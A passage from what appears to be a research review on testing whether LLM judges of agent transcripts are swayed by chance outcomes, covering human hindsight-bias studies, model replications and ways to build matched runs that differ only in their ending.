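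It is less clear whether the higher probability estimates are a mistake. A flood is some evidence that floods are likely, just as drawing a red card from an unfamiliar deck is some evidence that the deck has many red cards. Kneer and Skoczeń reply that the effect is much smaller when the same people consider both endings, and they conclude that people reject it on reflection. But the effect would shrink even if learning from a single flood were reasonable, because a reader who has seen both endings has no reason to give the two farms different odds. The smaller effect is therefore better evidence of bias in judgments of negligence than in estimates of the objective odds.

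The two endings are also poorly matched for a test of judges. One mentions workers who are pleased with their kitchens, and the other describes a slow and painful death. Any difference in ratings therefore combines the effects of the flood, its severity and the emotional force of the writing.

### The same farm, judged by language models

In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (2023), Almeida, Nunes and colleagues gave the flood case to GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat 70b, and collected up to 100 answers from each. The model first estimated the odds without knowing the ending, then read one of the endings and answered all six questions. Kneer and Skoczeń had used the same procedure, hoping that an early estimate would act as an anchor.

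The researchers report effects as Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average after the bad ending − average after the neutral ending) / standard deviation of the answers

The largest effect in people was 0.83. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 each showed effects of at least 1.43 on all six questions, and the largest was 5.97. Gemini Pro showed large effects on the two probability questions (3.00 and 2.70) but no significant effects on the other four. But it gave only 28 valid answers, and Almeida and colleagues doubt that it was responding to the case properly.

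Part of this gap between models and people arises because *d* divides the difference between means by the standard deviation, which is smaller for models. A hundred answers from one model are repeated readings by a single judge, and they vary less than the answers of a hundred people. The average standard deviation was 0.88 for the models and 1.62 for people, so a difference of one point gives a *d* of 1.14 in models and 0.62 in people. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) found the same problem when it repeated 14 psychology studies with models. At low temperatures the answers hardly varied, and the effect sizes came out too large.

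The smaller spread probably does not explain the whole difference. On the averages above, it would raise the largest human effect from 0.83 to about 1.5, still far below 5.97, although the spread on some questions may have been much smaller than average. Almeida and colleagues also compared the ratings themselves and found that the ending changed them by different amounts in models and in people. Three of these models therefore seem to have been more sensitive to the ending than people were, though *d* exaggerates how much more.

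Readers should be cautious about the Llama 2 result because the model's estimates already differed between the two groups (*d* = 0.60) before it learned the ending, when both groups had read the same text. The difference may be due to chance, or to the 46 answers the researchers discarded as invalid. If one ending made Llama 2 more likely to give an invalid answer, discarding those answers would have changed which early estimates remained. Testers who discard invalid answers should check that they are equally common after both endings.

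In a second experiment, Almeida and colleagues showed each model both endings together, without the early estimate. GPT-4 gave similar answers for both versions on probability, recklessness and negligence. It put the objective odds of a flood at 50% in both versions in all 99 valid trials, yet it still assigned more blame and punishment in the version with deaths. Claude 2.1's results were more mixed.

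| Claude 2.1's answer about Ms. Russel | *d*, one ending shown | *d*, both endings shown |
|---|---|---|
| Good reason to expect no flood | 5.97 | 1.76 |
| Recklessness | 5.21 | 1.92 |
| Negligence | 5.77 | 1.73 |
| Blame | 4.47 | 6.37 |
| Punishment | 2.86 | 5.62 |

For Llama 2, showing both endings increased every effect except the one on Ms. Russel's reasons. A test that puts both runs of a matched pair in one prompt may therefore hide a bias in one model and magnify it in another. It would also differ from ordinary use, where a judge reads a run with only one ending.

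### Hindsight in newer models

These four models date from 2023, and their successors may behave differently. *Lessons from Luck* found that lessons from chance failures misled the next run, but its exploratory results differed widely across 11 models from 2026. In six, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3, the chance failure influenced the next choice. The effect was below 10 percentage points in the other five, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

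Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, included a hindsight experiment with current models: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-120b and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. It uses 90 everyday situations, each with two possible results. A model estimates the probability of a result under four conditions:

- before it learns what happened;
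- after it learns that the result occurred, with an instruction to set this aside and predict from the situation alone;
- after it learns the result, with the same request for a prediction but no instruction to ignore anything;
- after it learns the result, with the original question simply repeated.

The main measure compares the second condition with the first and averages over the two results:

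*b* = ½ × [(estimate of result 1 after learning it − estimate before) + (estimate of result 2 after learning it − estimate before)]

If a model's estimates rose from 40% to 55% for one result and from 20% to 25% for the other, *b* would be 10 percentage points. Each result is treated in turn as the one that happened, so the measure doesn't depend on which was more plausible beforehand. It measures only hindsight bias, since there is no decision to rate.

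Jhang's wider aim was to test whether asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduces several biases. Of 45 preregistered tests, 11 confirmed a predicted direction, and only one effect exceeded the minimum size that Jhang had declared worth attention. That effect was an increase in gpt-oss-120b's error in the fourth condition, where the right answer is close to 100% because the model has just read that the result occurred. An error here is a failure to accept a stated fact, not hindsight bias or outcome bias, and it doesn't indicate the size of *b*. It still matters for matched tests, because they need a judge that has taken in the ending.

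Jhang also cites Matsuura and colleagues (2026), who compared models' judgements of clinical timelines and reported shifts consistent with hindsight. According to *Lessons from Luck*, the shifts appeared when the models saw complete timelines. A timeline is closer to an agent's record than a one-paragraph case is, because events follow one another and a judge can reread early ones in light of later ones. But a complete timeline may add later tests and treatments as well as the ending, so the shifts may not come from the outcome alone.

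Larger test collections cover hindsight bias along with many others. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases with 30,000 pairs of prompts. Each pair has a control version and a version with an added element meant to trigger the bias. GPT-4o filled in the details from 200 management scenarios. They found evidence of every bias, including hindsight bias, in at least some models.

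The battery's bias score is hard to translate into points on a judge's scale. It measures how far each of two answers is from a reference value, then divides the difference between those distances by the larger one. Distances of 1 and 2 therefore produce the same score as distances of 3 and 6, although the second pair of answers is three times as far apart. This makes the battery more useful for finding out whether a model is susceptible than for predicting how much a step score would change.

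### What a one-paragraph case leaves out

Written cases are useful because the tester controls every word. In the bypass case, the patient, the odds and the decision stay the same, and no later actions intervene. The judge also has all the information the decision maker had, because the paragraph contains all of it. Few agent logs are nearly as controlled or complete.

That control depends on leaving out most of what a judge of agents has to read. The case has no tool outputs to check against the agent's claims, and it contains only one decision, so the judge never has to work out which of 60 steps caused a failure. The case also states the roulette wheel's odds, which keeps hindsight bias from distorting them. A judge reading a real log has to estimate the odds, and knowing the outcome can bias that estimate.

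Baron and Hershey also made their cases difficult on purpose. They chose the 8% death rate after a pilot study because it made the decision seem hard, and the average ratings of the bypass decision are near the middle of the scale. Knowing the outcome can easily change how someone judges a close decision, but it may have much less effect on how they judge a step that is plainly right, such as checking eligibility before a refund. The size of the effect in these cases therefore should not be assumed to hold for routine steps.

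The other weakness is that there is no objective standard for judging the decision. Whether five more years and relief from pain are worth an 8% risk of death depends on the patient's values. A tester can still measure outcome sensitivity, but cannot tell whether the rating after a success or the one after a failure is more accurate.

One of Baron and Hershey's cases does have a calculable answer. A woman has a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her physician have agreed to treat it immediately only if the probability reaches 20%. An X-ray detects 80% of cancers and gives a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. After a positive result, the probability of cancer would be

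(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.04 / 0.23 ≈ 17%

The physician should skip the X-ray, because it has its own costs and dangers and even a positive result could not change the treatment. On the scale from −30 to 30, participants rated ordering the needless X-ray 16.8 if the woman turned out to be healthy and 11.2 if she had cancer. They rated skipping it −1.0 and −9.3. The outcome moved the ratings by 5.6 points for ordering the X-ray and 8.3 points for skipping it, but participants also preferred the wrong decision by about 19 points on average. If the experimenters had used people's intuitions to measure the quality of the decisions, they would have labelled the good decision as the bad one.

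### Could the models have seen the cases before?

Baron and Hershey's paper was published in 1988, the materials for the flood case are on a public website, and Jhang's everyday situations come from a public dataset. Any of these may have been in a model's training data, so Jhang treats *b* as a shift in the model's estimates after it learns the outcome and does not rule out that memory contributed to the shift.

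Recognizing a famous case could lower or raise the outcome bias a model shows. A model trained on text about outcome bias may give both versions of a famous case the same score because that is the expected answer, but still score two versions of a customer's refund log differently. Or it may reproduce the pattern that the published studies reported in people.

Uniform answers don't establish that a model already knows a case. Almeida and colleagues also tested models on a well-known case about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme without caring how it affects the environment. When the programme does harm, 82% of people consider the harm intentional, but when it helps, only 23% consider the benefit intentional. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro always called the harm intentional and never the benefit. Those answers may be memorised, but GPT-4 also gave the same answer every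 time in six of nine cases about deception from a study that had not yet appeared in print.

A better check is to write a new case with the same structure and compare the outcome effects in the two cases. Malberg and colleagues' generated scenarios are a step in this direction, and *Lessons from Luck* used invented tool names in 256 synthetic tasks. If a model shows no outcome effect in the bypass case but a two-point effect in a new case about a refund, the new case is better evidence of how the model will judge an agent.

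## How can chance give identical actions different outcomes?

The author of a one-paragraph case can choose any ending, but the environment determines how an agent's run ends. To get two endings from the same actions, a tester should look for a cause unrelated to the agent, and chance is the most convenient one. The tester can replay recorded actions until chance produces a different outcome, search old logs for runs that differed only by chance, or write the run and assign its outcome.

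### Replaying the same actions

Suppose the refund desk is a simulation in which the bank rejects 2% of transfers at random. A *seed* is a number that fixes the sequence a random number generator produces, so the tester can change which transfers the bank rejects by changing the seed.

1. Record one run, with every action and everything the environment returned.
2. Start a fresh copy of the environment from the same saved state, with the original seed.
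3. Repeat the recorded actions and check that every response the agent read before the judged step matches the original.
4. Change the seed just before the bank decides, and record the outcome.
5. Repeat with new seeds until there is at least one success and one failure, then keep one of each.

If each replay fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing both outcomes in *n* replays is

1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

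An action that fails 2% of the time has an 18% chance of failing at least once in 10 replays and an 87% chance in 100. In practice the failure rate is often unknown and may be zero on the tester's machine. Software engineers have this problem with flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others even though the code is the same. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) re-ran 137 tests that an earlier study had found to be flaky. On the new hardware, only 62 both passed and failed, and 61 gave the same result in all 100 runs.

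Many simulated environments contain no chance, so the tester has to add some. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) compares ways of doing this in a collection of video games used to test agents. Some would spoil a matched pair. Occasionally replacing the agent's action with a random one means the two runs no longer contain the same actions, and starting from different states changes the prefix. A random fault in the bank's answer is safer because it affects only what follows the judged step.

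Chance can also make trajectories diverge too early. *DSLE* (2026), a test environment built on the video game Dark Souls, replayed one list of actions ten times from the same saved game. The fighters' health differed between runs by step 12, and the runs ended after 134 to 200 steps, because the game's timing and the opponent's behaviour were not seeded. Any two runs could match for at most 11 steps, and perhaps fewer, since the test logged health but not position.

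### Hidden state and leftover effects

Setting a seed does not guarantee a faithful replay either. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone, music, payment and other apps. They counted a run as reproduced if the printed outputs, database changes and test results all matched in two fresh attempts. They reproduced 42 runs with the declared seed and 68 when they reset the random number generator before every interaction.

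Most of the 29 mismatches under the declared seed were superficial. In 25 of them, the replay printed different text because of the expiry times of login tokens, the codes that prove a user has logged in. When Liu and Lu let these replays finish, 24 produced the same database changes and test results as the originals, and one ran out of time. The other four had the right outputs and results but left different data in the phone app.

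Two replays can match on all of these checks and still differ in a way that matters. In one case, one replay had used a single login token throughout and the other had used 20. Liu and Lu then ran the same extra program in both, which logged out and tried to change a playlist with the first token. The service accepted the change in one replay and rejected it in the other. The logout had cancelled a different token in each replay, so the actions differed even though the code was identical, and the replays were not a true matched pair. This difference was not visible in the original log, which printed only the first token.

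A tester therefore has to decide how strictly to compare replays. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a protocol for diagnosing agent failures, requires every observation to match byte for byte. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) first masks details such as timestamps, temporary file paths and process numbers, using 26 rules fixed before the first agent run. Masking is reasonable for a judge test if the judge also reads the masked text, because otherwise it sees differences that the check ignored. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) proposes that researchers report how well their replays agree before interpreting any results, which would be sensible for judge tests too.

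Replays can also affect one another. In *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) replayed fixed tool calls to a service that saved changes after a short delay. When two runs shared the service, a late change from the first altered the score of the second in 150 of 200 pairs. This never happened when each run had separate storage, or when the researchers waited for the change and then reset the service. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes the opposite problem with outside services, where replaying a stored "success" message does not recreate the object that the original call created, so a later call may fail only because the object is missing.

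The recorded outcome can also depend on when a run is scored. Casheekar and Tangirala's delayed changes all succeeded eventually, but scoring each run as soon as the agent stopped recorded 0 successes out of 150, while waiting recorded 150. A tester who checked one replay early and another late could therefore record different outcomes for two runs that both succeeded. The researchers chose the delays, so these counts show that scoring time can change the result but don't measure how often it does.

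A replay repeats the recorded actions without running the agent, so the agent cannot react if a fault occurs halfway through. Replay therefore works best when the random event comes after the last action.

### Which runs survive the replay

Keeping only runs that both succeed and fail when replayed skews the sample toward fragile runs. With ten replays, a run that fails half the time produces both outcomes 99.8% of the time, while a run that fails 2% of the time does so only 18% of the time. The skew matters if a judge reacts differently to likely failures than to rare ones. A tester who controls the fault can avoid it by giving every run the same failure rate.

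The replay check also affects which runs enter the test. With the declared seed, all 41 runs with at most one login passed Liu and Lu's check, but only 1 of the 30 with more logins did, and none of the 20 that used several apps. Resetting the random number generator raised those last two results to 27 of 30 and 18 of 20. A tester who used only the declared seed would have had no pairs from tasks that used several apps.

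The more reliably a replay reproduces a run, the less its outcome is likely to vary. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which trains coding agents on replayed runs, filters its environments for consistency over three reruns. If such a filter requires the same final result each time, it will discard many runs that could have provided a pair. In Liu and Lu's study, all 70 runs whose final result could be checked remained failures when replayed under both methods. A faithful replay should do this, so the tester has to introduce chance deliberately, after the prefix has matched.

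### Finding pairs in existing logs

A company that has run an agent thousands of times may already have matched pairs. To find them, the tester groups runs of the same task, removes details such as timestamps, and looks for runs with the same actions but different results. The tester then compares what the agents had read before the judged step and tries to find out why the results differed. These *natural pairs* have the advantage of real outcomes and error messages.

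Opposite outcomes are easy to find. Bjarnason and colleagues estimated that DeepSWE-preview, a coding agent, would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% every time, so on about 37% of tasks, five attempts would include both a success and a failure. But the actions almost never match, since these runs diverged within the first 1% of their text. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) had 69 failed robot runs for which there was also a success from the same starting state, and in these pairs the actions differed from the first step.

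Looser matching finds more pairs, but the actions in each pair are less alike. A search by tool name alone, for example, would pair a $60 refund with an $80 one. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran agents repeatedly on identical requests. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, they averaged 0.87 for using the same tools in the same order and 0.69 for giving those tools the same arguments. Even when the tools matched exactly, the written answers were identical less than 5% of the time.

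*GraphACM* (2026) offers a more careful way to search. It represents equivalent states from repeated runs as a single point on a graph, and each action as a line leaving that point. It is designed to measure how consistently an agent behaves, but a tester could use the graph to find two runs that reached the same state by different routes and then took the same action. The judge would still see the different routes, so the tester would need to remove them or give both records the same route.

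A log may not record why identical actions had different outcomes. Suppose two agents issue the same refund, one on Monday and the other on Friday, and only the Friday transfer fails. The bank may have had a random fault, or it may have displayed a warning on Friday that the agent read and the log omitted. If there was a warning, the agents had different information, and it could be fair for the judge to give the Friday agent a lower score. A delayed result or a change left by an earlier run can also make the cause unclear, and the tester cannot control for either after the runs are over.

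Because agents react to errors, exact pairs come mainly from runs whose outcome arrived after the last action. Short runs are also more likely to match. If two runs had a 90% chance of matching at each step, independent of the other steps, 35% of ten-step pairs would match at every step, but only 0.2% of sixty-step pairs would. Sound decisions are probably overrepresented too, because there are fewer ways to follow a procedure than to depart from it. Natural pairs may be good for checking whether an effect found elsewhere also appears in real logs, but they are a poor basis for the main test.

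### Writing the run and assigning the outcome

The third method is to write the whole record. The tester describes a task, decides what the agent knows and does, and writes a successful ending and a failed one of similar length. The tester then adds each ending to the same text to make the pair, and compares the two files to confirm that nothing else differs. No environment runs, so there is no hidden state or timing to control.

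*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) uses this method to study why small models repeat a tool call that has just failed. It presents the same decision point with either a failure or an invented success, and keeps the instructions, goal and earlier steps byte-for-byte identical across all versions of an item. One version reports only that the call failed. A test of AI judges could use that version to separate the effect of failure from the effect of a long or alarming error message.

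The scripted actions still have to make sense with either ending. Good and bad decisions can also differ in more than quality, for example if the author has the agent carefully explain one and leave the other unexplained.

Every script yields both outcomes, so the author selects the sample rather than luck. If all the scripts involve a clear choice between two tools, the results apply only to choices of that kind. The results also do not measure how often chance failures occur in real use, because the author has made half the runs fail.

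### The experiment in *Lessons from Luck*

The most thorough experiment with assigned outcomes is *Lessons from Luck*, which Kazuki Nakayashiki ran in October 2026. It tests whether a lesson written after a lucky or unlucky run changes what an agent does next. It uses 256 synthetic worlds, each with a routine task, such as exporting sales records, and two tools that can do it. The tools cost the same, but in a log of their last 180 to 365 runs, one succeeded 80–93% of the time and the other 50–70%.

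In one sample world, the first tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the second in 145 of 240. One more failure would lower the first tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, too small a drop to justify switching. Nakayashiki accepted a world only if the better tool would remain clearly better after any one additional result.

Each world has four scripted runs, in the two-by-two design of good and bad decisions with good and bad outcomes. The agent reads the log, calls either the better or the worse tool, and gets a success or a temporary error such as "upstream temporarily unavailable". The experiment then has two stages:

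1. A model reads one of the runs and writes a lesson from it. The instructions come from ReasoningBank, a published memory system for agents, which has one set for successful runs and another for failed ones.
2. A fresh session of the same model prepares for the next run. It sees the log, the tool and result of the previous run, and one memory item, and it names the tool it would call first.

The memory item could be the lesson from that run, the lesson from the same decision with the opposite outcome, an irrelevant fact, or an unexplained order to use the worse tool. It could also be a lesson written under one of two changed sets of instructions.

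Nakayashiki tested 11 models and collected 90,084 valid answers. Before the main run, he published the worlds, prompts and analysis code with a timestamp, so he could not choose the main comparison after seeing the results. Pilot runs had shaped the design, but he did not use their data. A separate AI agent rewrote the analysis from the published plan and got the same numbers. However, the study has a single author, AI assistants did most of the work, and no outside human reviewer had assessed it.

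### What the lesson added

Simply comparing choices after a failure and after a success would not isolate the lesson. The model also sees the previous result in its record, and the failure might put it off the better tool without any lesson. Nakayashiki therefore used a *difference in differences*. Let *Y* be the proportion of answers that name the worse tool. After a good decision, the effect of the lesson is

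[*Y*(failure, lesson) − *Y*(success, lesson)] − [*Y*(failure, irrelevant item) − *Y*(success, irrelevant item)]

The second bracket measures how much the reported failure alone changes the choice. Subtracting it leaves the additional change that comes with the lesson. The table gives the rates averaged over the 11 models.

| Previous run | Lesson from that run | Lesson from the opposite outcome | Irrelevant item |
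|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool, success | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Better tool, failure | 11.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Worse tool, success | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Worse tool, failure | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

For the better tool, the interaction is (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points, which *Lessons from Luck* reports as +0.112 (95% interval +0.097 to +0.126). The models could still see the log, in which the tool they were abandoning had the better record.

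The lesson had this effect only when the record also reported a failure. When the record reported a success, the lesson written from a failure led to the choice of the worse tool 0.2% of the time. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the lesson's advice from the effect of mentioning the failure twice, because no memory item only repeated that the tool had failed. Nakayashiki names such an item as the most direct control to add next.

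A lucky success had almost no effect. The corresponding calculation for the worse tool is (0.4 − 0.0) − (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.5. One explanation is that the log contains a strong reason to reject the worse tool, whatever the lesson recommends. Another is that in ReasoningBank's instructions for failed runs, the model is told to work out why the run failed and how to prevent it, which encourages a change even when nothing was wrong. The scripted agent also calls the better tool "the more reliable tool" but gives no reason for using the worse one.

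### When a failure might mean something

Half of the worlds had a sentence in the log stating that failures were independent, one-off events. The effect was +0.042 in these worlds and +0.181 in the other half.

When the log includes the sentence, choosing the worse tool is plainly a mistake. Without it, switching is easier to defend because the last failure could mean that the better tool is currently broken. Most of the average effect therefore comes from cases where the error is less clear. But models that had the same log, the same reported failure and an irrelevant memory item hardly ever switched, so the possibility of a fault was not enough to change their choice. The lesson contained no new observation about the tools.

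Even so, a model could have thought that a lesson drew on experience missing from the log, because the prompt described the memory items only as saved from earlier runs. The comparison between the two halves is also only descriptive, because they contain different worlds. Running the same world with and without the sentence would test its effect properly.

### Differences between models

Models vary widely around the average. The table gives each model's effect when the better tool failed by chance, and how often the model then named the worse tool under each set of writing instructions.

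| Model | Effect (points) | Original instructions | With a note on decision quality | One instruction for both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 35.2 | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7 | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.6 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5 | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
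| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.7 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1 | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The results for individual models are exploratory, and small effects can depend on how a single answer is counted. In one answer, Claude Haiku 5.5 named one tool but gave a reason for choosing the other. Counting that answer by its reason instead of the tool it named would have made the planned tests detect an effect in that model.

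Each model read only the lessons it had written, so a large effect could come from writing worse lessons or from following them too readily. Obedience alone does not explain the pattern, because lessons from chance failures misled both Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7. Kimi K3 never followed the unexplained order to use the worse tool, and Grok 4.7 followed it in only 4 of 1,024 answers.

### The changed instructions

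The first change added three sentences to ReasoningBank's instructions. The writer was told to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand, not to treat a single outcome as evidence by itself, and to recommend something different only if the decision had been unsound. Across all models, the rate of choosing the worse tool after a chance failure fell from 11.6% to 7.5%.

For the second change, the writer received the same neutral instruction after successes and failures, and was told to say so if nothing needed to change. The rate fell to 3.1%. Nakayashiki calls this instruction "outcome-blind" in the registered plan, but the writer still read how the run had ended.

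No planned test compared the two changes directly, so it is unclear which is better. It is also unclear why the neutral instruction worked, because it both removed the separate failure instruction and added permission to change nothing. Neither change helped every model: among the six with the largest effects, the note met the planned standard for reducing harm in three and the neutral instruction met it in five. Mistral Large 4 was misled about as often under all three instructions.

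More importantly, every failure in the experiment was uninformative. A writer that never recommends a change after a failure would do well here, but it would also keep recommending a broken tool. A useful instruction has to make the writer respond less to bad luck without making it respond less to real evidence, and the experiment tested only the first requirement.

### From a written lesson to a step score

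*Lessons from Luck* tests a model that writes a lesson and later chooses a tool, rather than measuring a judge's step score. Its result therefore reflects both how the outcome influences the lesson and how the model uses that lesson. Either stage could produce the effect, and both seem to matter in the printed examples.

In one example, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that an agent whose backup tool fails should try the other tool in the same run. This advice is sensible and doesn't criticise the original choice, but the model then applied it to the first choice of the next run, before anything had failed. It would have made the same mistake even if a judge had given the original decision full marks.

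A choice between two tools can also hide a bias. Suppose a chance failure lowers a model's rating of the better tool from 9 to 7, while the worse tool stays at 3. The model still chooses the better tool, so the experiment records an effect of zero, but the model's outcome sensitivity as a judge would be two points. The zeros for Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol are therefore weak evidence about whether chance outcomes bias their step scores. The same applies to the tiny effect of lucky successes, because a judge might give the worse tool a few extra points without preferring it.

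The existing materials could provide a partial answer. The public lessons include about 2,800 that the models wrote under the original instructions after the better tool failed by chance. Readers who did not know the study's aim could count how many of these criticised the choice of tool and do the same for lessons written after a success. Comparing the two would separate the written assessment from its later use, although the assessment would still be a lesson rather than a score.

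A direct test would keep the four scripted runs in each world and replace both stages with a judge. Mohammadi had already built a test in this form, which used a scripted agent to test a judge. The judge would read one run in a fresh session and score the tool call from 0 to 10, considering only what the agent knew when it made the call. For each world, the tester would calculate the judge's outcome sensitivity separately for the good decision and the bad one.

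This test doesn't need the second subtraction in Nakayashiki's contrast. That subtraction removed the effect of a reported failure on a reader who also had a lesson, but here the tester wants to measure the effect of a reported failure.

The scripts would need several changes. The agent should explain both decisions or neither, and the success message should be as long as the error message. Each world should appear with and without the sentence about independent failures, so that the same decision can be compared under both versions of the record. The judge should also score each record several times, since the original experiment collected only one answer per condition. With 256 worlds, four runs per world, two versions of each record and five scores per version, each judge would give 10,240 scores.

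Finally, the test should include some failures that reveal a bad decision. A script could have the agent misread the log and call the worse tool, believing it was better, then end with a supervisor pointing out the mistake. A judge that had missed the misreading should then lower its score. If it ignores both the supervisor and the random error, it is probably ignoring outcomes altogether rather than distinguishing bad luck from a bad decision.

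## How can an ending be reversed without changing the actions?

Written scripts and simulated faults provide both endings from the start. A developer with logs from a real agent usually has only one ending for each run and has to create the other. The developer can reverse a line that states the verdict, rewrite the environment's last output, or change the environment so that the same actions actually produce a different ending.

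### One coding run in four versions

Suppose a shop's software crashes on prices that contain a comma, such as "1,200". An agent opens the relevant file and adds code that removes commas before converting the text to a number. It runs the 12 price tests, which pass, then submits the change and stops. A server then runs the shop's full set of 40 tests and adds a report to the log, followed by a line with the result. The judge must score the step in which the agent added the code.

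All 40 tests passed in the original run. One of them fetches exchange rates, which have nothing to do with commas, from an outside service, so the tester can use that service to make the run fail.

| Version | Server's test report | Result line | Exchange-rate service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 passed | Success | Working |
| Verdict line reversed | 40 passed | Failure | Working |
| Last observation rewritten | 39 passed, 1 failed (exchange rates timed out) | Failure | Working |
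| Environment changed | 39 passed, 1 failed (exchange rates timed out) | Failure | Switched off |

Reversing the verdict line is by far the easiest edit. A simple program can do it to thousands of logs, including old ones whose environment no longer exists. In this run, however, the new line contradicts the test report above it. A judge that lowers its score may be reacting to the failure or to the contradiction, while an unchanged score may only mean that the judge relied on the test report.

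The edit is safer when the log contains no other sign of the ending, for example because hidden tests decide the result and the log never shows their output. Even then, a bare "failure" has no stated cause, so the judge has some reason to suspect the agent's code and lower the score.

Rewriting the last observation lets the tester choose a harmless cause for the failure. It takes more work, because the number of passes, the name of the failed test and the error message must agree with one another and with the earlier steps. The timeout is consistent with those steps, but a failed comma test would contradict both the agent's own successful run of that test and the code, which a judge could see now converts "1,200" correctly.

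A rewritten report is good enough for a judge that only reads, but a judge that can run the tests would find that all 40 still pass. For that kind of judge, the tester needs to switch off the exchange-rate service after the agent's last action, replay the run and keep the report that the server produces. The report will include details that a tester might not think to write, and a judge that reruns the tests will get the same failure as long as the service stays off. This edit is the most realistic, but it takes the most work because it requires a working copy of the software and the kind of replay checks that Liu and Lu found necessary.

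A real failure can still make a poor test if the agent could have prevented it. For example, the tester could add a hidden test for European prices such as "1.200,50", which the agent's code would fail without any change to the actions. But a judge could fairly argue that a careful agent would have thought of European prices. The timeout avoids this problem because the agent could not have prevented it by removing commas differently.

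A sensible compromise is to make two versions of a small sample of runs, one by changing the environment and the other by rewriting the last observation. If a judge that only reads the transcript shows similar outcome sensitivity in both, the tester can rewrite the last observation for the remaining runs, which takes less work.

### Checking that only the outcome changed

An edit may affect the score for reasons unrelated to the outcome, such as an odd line break or an error message in the wrong style. Let *e* be the number of points a record loses simply because someone has edited it, and let *S* be the judge's outcome sensitivity, as before. If the tester starts with a successful run and edits it into a failure, the measured difference is

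*J*(original, good) − *J*(edited, bad) = *S* + *e*

If the tester starts with a failed run and edits it into a success, the difference is

*J*(edited, good) − *J*(original, bad) = *S* − *e*

If the true sensitivity *S* is 1 point and the editing effect *e* is 0.5, the two measurements would be 1.5 and 0.5. Averaging them gives the true sensitivity, but only if *S* and *e* are the same for both groups of runs. They may differ because runs that originally failed tend to involve harder tasks and worse steps.

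A control edit avoids that assumption. The tester makes a second edited copy of the successful run, changing about as much text as the first edit did but keeping the outcome the same. In the shop's report, the new line might read "40 passed (exchange rates took 0.8 seconds)". Comparing the original with this copy estimates *e*. Comparing this copy with the edited failure estimates *S*, because both contain an edit of about the same length.

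Editing in both directions is still worthwhile, since a judge may respond differently to runs that were originally successes than to those that were originally failures. *TrajBias* reports that, in controlled pairs of coding-agent trajectories, outcome information shifts judges' process scores in both directions, and that the opposing shifts cancel when pooled. A tester who only turns successes into failures could miss part of such a pattern.

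*Time to REFLECT* (2026) inserts faults into the records of research agents to see whether judges notice them, and its editing rules would work equally well for reversing outcomes. A language model edits one place in the record, makes the change plausible and as small as possible, and leaves the surrounding steps alone. Automatic filters then remove pairs with formatting problems or no real change. Two annotators check that the edited version contains the intended fault, that the original does not, and that the edit has introduced no other major fault. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.86. In an outcome test, annotators would check for the opposite ending instead of a fault.

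Those annotators know what they are looking for, so the tester needs readers who know nothing about the test to judge whether the edit looks natural. Each reader sees the two versions side by side and tries to pick the edited one. Over 100 pairs, a reader who guesses will get between 40 and 60 right about 96% of the time, so 75 correct answers would mean that many edits are visible. Half the pairs should have an edited success and half an edited failure. Otherwise, a reader who always picks the failure could score well without noticing anything wrong with the text.

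A result near 50 does not prove that every edit is invisible. If 10% of the edits were obvious and the reader guessed on the rest, the expected result would be 55 out of 100. Asking readers to explain their choices would help find the obvious edits. Giving the same task to a language model would also help, since an AI judge may notice patterns that people overlook.

### Labels that move judges whatever they claim

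Several studies have kept the judged material fixed and changed only a label or an opinion attached to it, which is close to reversing the verdict line. One of them shows clearly why the control edit matters. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had five small open models compare pairs of summaries. The labels named the author of each summary, either a language model or a traditional program that extracts sentences from the document. They concerned authorship rather than success, but the design would suit outcomes too. There were five conditions:

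- *Blind*: no labels;
- *Truth*: summary 1 has the language-model label and summary 2 the traditional one;
- *Flip*: the labels are swapped;
- *Placebo*: the summaries have credible-looking badges that carry no information;
- *Reveal-After*: the judge decides with the swapped labels, then sees the original ones and decides again.

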